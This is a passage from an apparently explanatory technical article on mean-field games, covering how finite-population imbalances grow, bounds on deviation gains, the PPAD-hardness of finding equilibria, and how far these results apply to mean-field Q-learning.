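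The game magnifies small majorities. Agents start on the left or the right with equal probability. In each round of two steps, they first choose action A or B, and then move to a side at random. The larger side attracts more than its share, until everyone ends up there. In an infinite population the split stays exactly even, and the only equilibrium is to choose between A and B at random. In a finite population chance can make the split uneven, and in the proof the imbalance grows about fivefold per round. With a million agents, a typical initial split is 50.05% to 49.95%. After four rounds, more than 80% are on one side, while the mean-field solution still assumes an even split. Once all agents are on the same side, they lose reward in every round by choosing at random.

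Long finite games have a good policy that solving the infinite game does not produce. Yardim and colleagues remark that this policy is the same at every step, and that an agent could gain only about $\log_2 N/H$ per step by deviating from it.

They also study stationary mean-field games, which continue forever with a population distribution that stays constant. If no policy lets a step magnify differences between distributions, the gain from deviating is at most $O\big((1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt{N}\big)$. Without this condition, for any discount $\gamma$ between $1/\sqrt2$ and 1, there are games with a unique equilibrium in which the gain is at least of order $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. The table shows how slowly this lower bound falls:

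| Discount $\gamma$ | Lower bound on the gain | Factor in $N$ that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $N^{-0.32}$ | 8.6 |
| 0.9 | $N^{-0.15}$ | 96 |
| 0.99 | $N^{-0.014}$ | about $6\times10^{20}$ |

These are worst cases, and they don't arise in many applications. If the population affects rewards but not transitions, $L$ is at most 1 and the exponential growth disappears. The routing game has only one step, so an imbalance has no time to grow.

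### When an equilibrium is hard to find

Even when a mean-field equilibrium would be a good approximation, computing it may be impractical. Yardim and colleagues prove that three problems are PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. No algorithm solves any of the three in polynomial time on every input unless PPAD equals P, which most researchers doubt.

- In a stationary game, it is hard to find a distribution that stays approximately constant under a given policy. This is only a preliminary step, before anyone asks whether the policy is a good one. The result holds for some fixed level of accuracy.
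- In a game with two steps, it is hard to find an approximate equilibrium, even if the population does not affect the transitions. This also holds for some fixed level of accuracy, relative to the number of states.
- The two-step problem remains hard if rewards are linear in the population distribution, provided that the required accuracy is part of the input. An algorithm that is fast at moderate accuracy could still exist in this case.

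The proof for linear rewards turns any two-player game into a mean-field game. Half the population plays the role of player 1 and half plays player 2. In the first step, each agent picks one of its role's strategies and moves to a state that represents it. In the second step, it receives the average payoff of that strategy against the strategies chosen by the other half. An equilibrium of the mean-field game then gives an equilibrium of the two-player game, so finding the first is in general no easier than finding the second.

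Games with more structure can be much easier. One useful property is monotonicity, which roughly means that crowding an option makes it less attractive. The routing game has it. For two population distributions $\nu$ and $\nu'$ with loads $m$ and $m'$,

$$\sum_{x,a}(\nu-\nu')\big[r(x,a,m)-r(x,a,m')\big] = -\frac{1}{C_{\max}}\sum_e (m_e-m'_e)\big[\ell_e(m_e)-\ell_e(m'_e)\big] \le 0,$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the constant that scales travel costs to the range from 0 to 1. Each term of the last sum is positive or zero because a road with a higher load is slower. One can find an equilibrium of this game by minimizing a convex function. Apart from the small fixed route costs, this function is the sum of $\int_0^{m_e}\ell_e(z)\,dz$ over all roads. The planner would instead minimize the total travel time, which is the sum of $m_e\,\ell_e(m_e)$. A neural network's predicted rewards need not be monotone,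 so planning with them can be harder than planning with the true ones.

Adding enough randomness can also make an equilibrium easier to find, but it biases the solution, as in the high-temperature examples above.

### Which results apply to MF-Q?

The basic averaging argument still applies. If an agent's n neighbours choose independently given the state, their mean action differs from its expected value by an amount of order 1/√n. A Q-function that changes smoothly with the mean action then has a random error of the same order. As with the cars at the intersection, this error is small with hundreds of neighbours but considerable with four.

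The bounds on the gain from deviating apply to MF-Q only in a special case. In a game without states, where every agent has all the others as neighbours, the mean action is the population distribution. Yardim and colleagues list an earlier bound of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ for such games with smooth rewards. If MF-Q reached the mean-field equilibrium there, this bound would apply to its policy. In games with states, the bounds concern policies that solve a problem involving the distribution of states, and MF-Q neither computes nor uses that distribution.

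MF-Q's convergence guarantee does not carry over either. Guo and colleagues (2019) used a similar technique to learn mean-field games, first fixing the mean field and then responding with a Boltzmann policy. But MF-Q's proof relies on strong assumptions about every stage game and has gaps. *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* cites the need for such assumptions as a reason to solve the problem with infinitely many agents instead. Yang adds that MF-Q's update and proofs use the mean action and assume that all agents move together, so replacing the mean action with a population distribution requires a new theory.

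The negative results also apply to MF-Q to different degrees. The six-state game concerns agents in a finite population that follow a policy computed for an infinite one. MF-Q trains in the finite population, so its agents experience the growing imbalance and can adapt to it if their state includes the share of agents on each side. The hardness results still apply to MF-Q, because no learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time in every finite game unless PPAD equals P.
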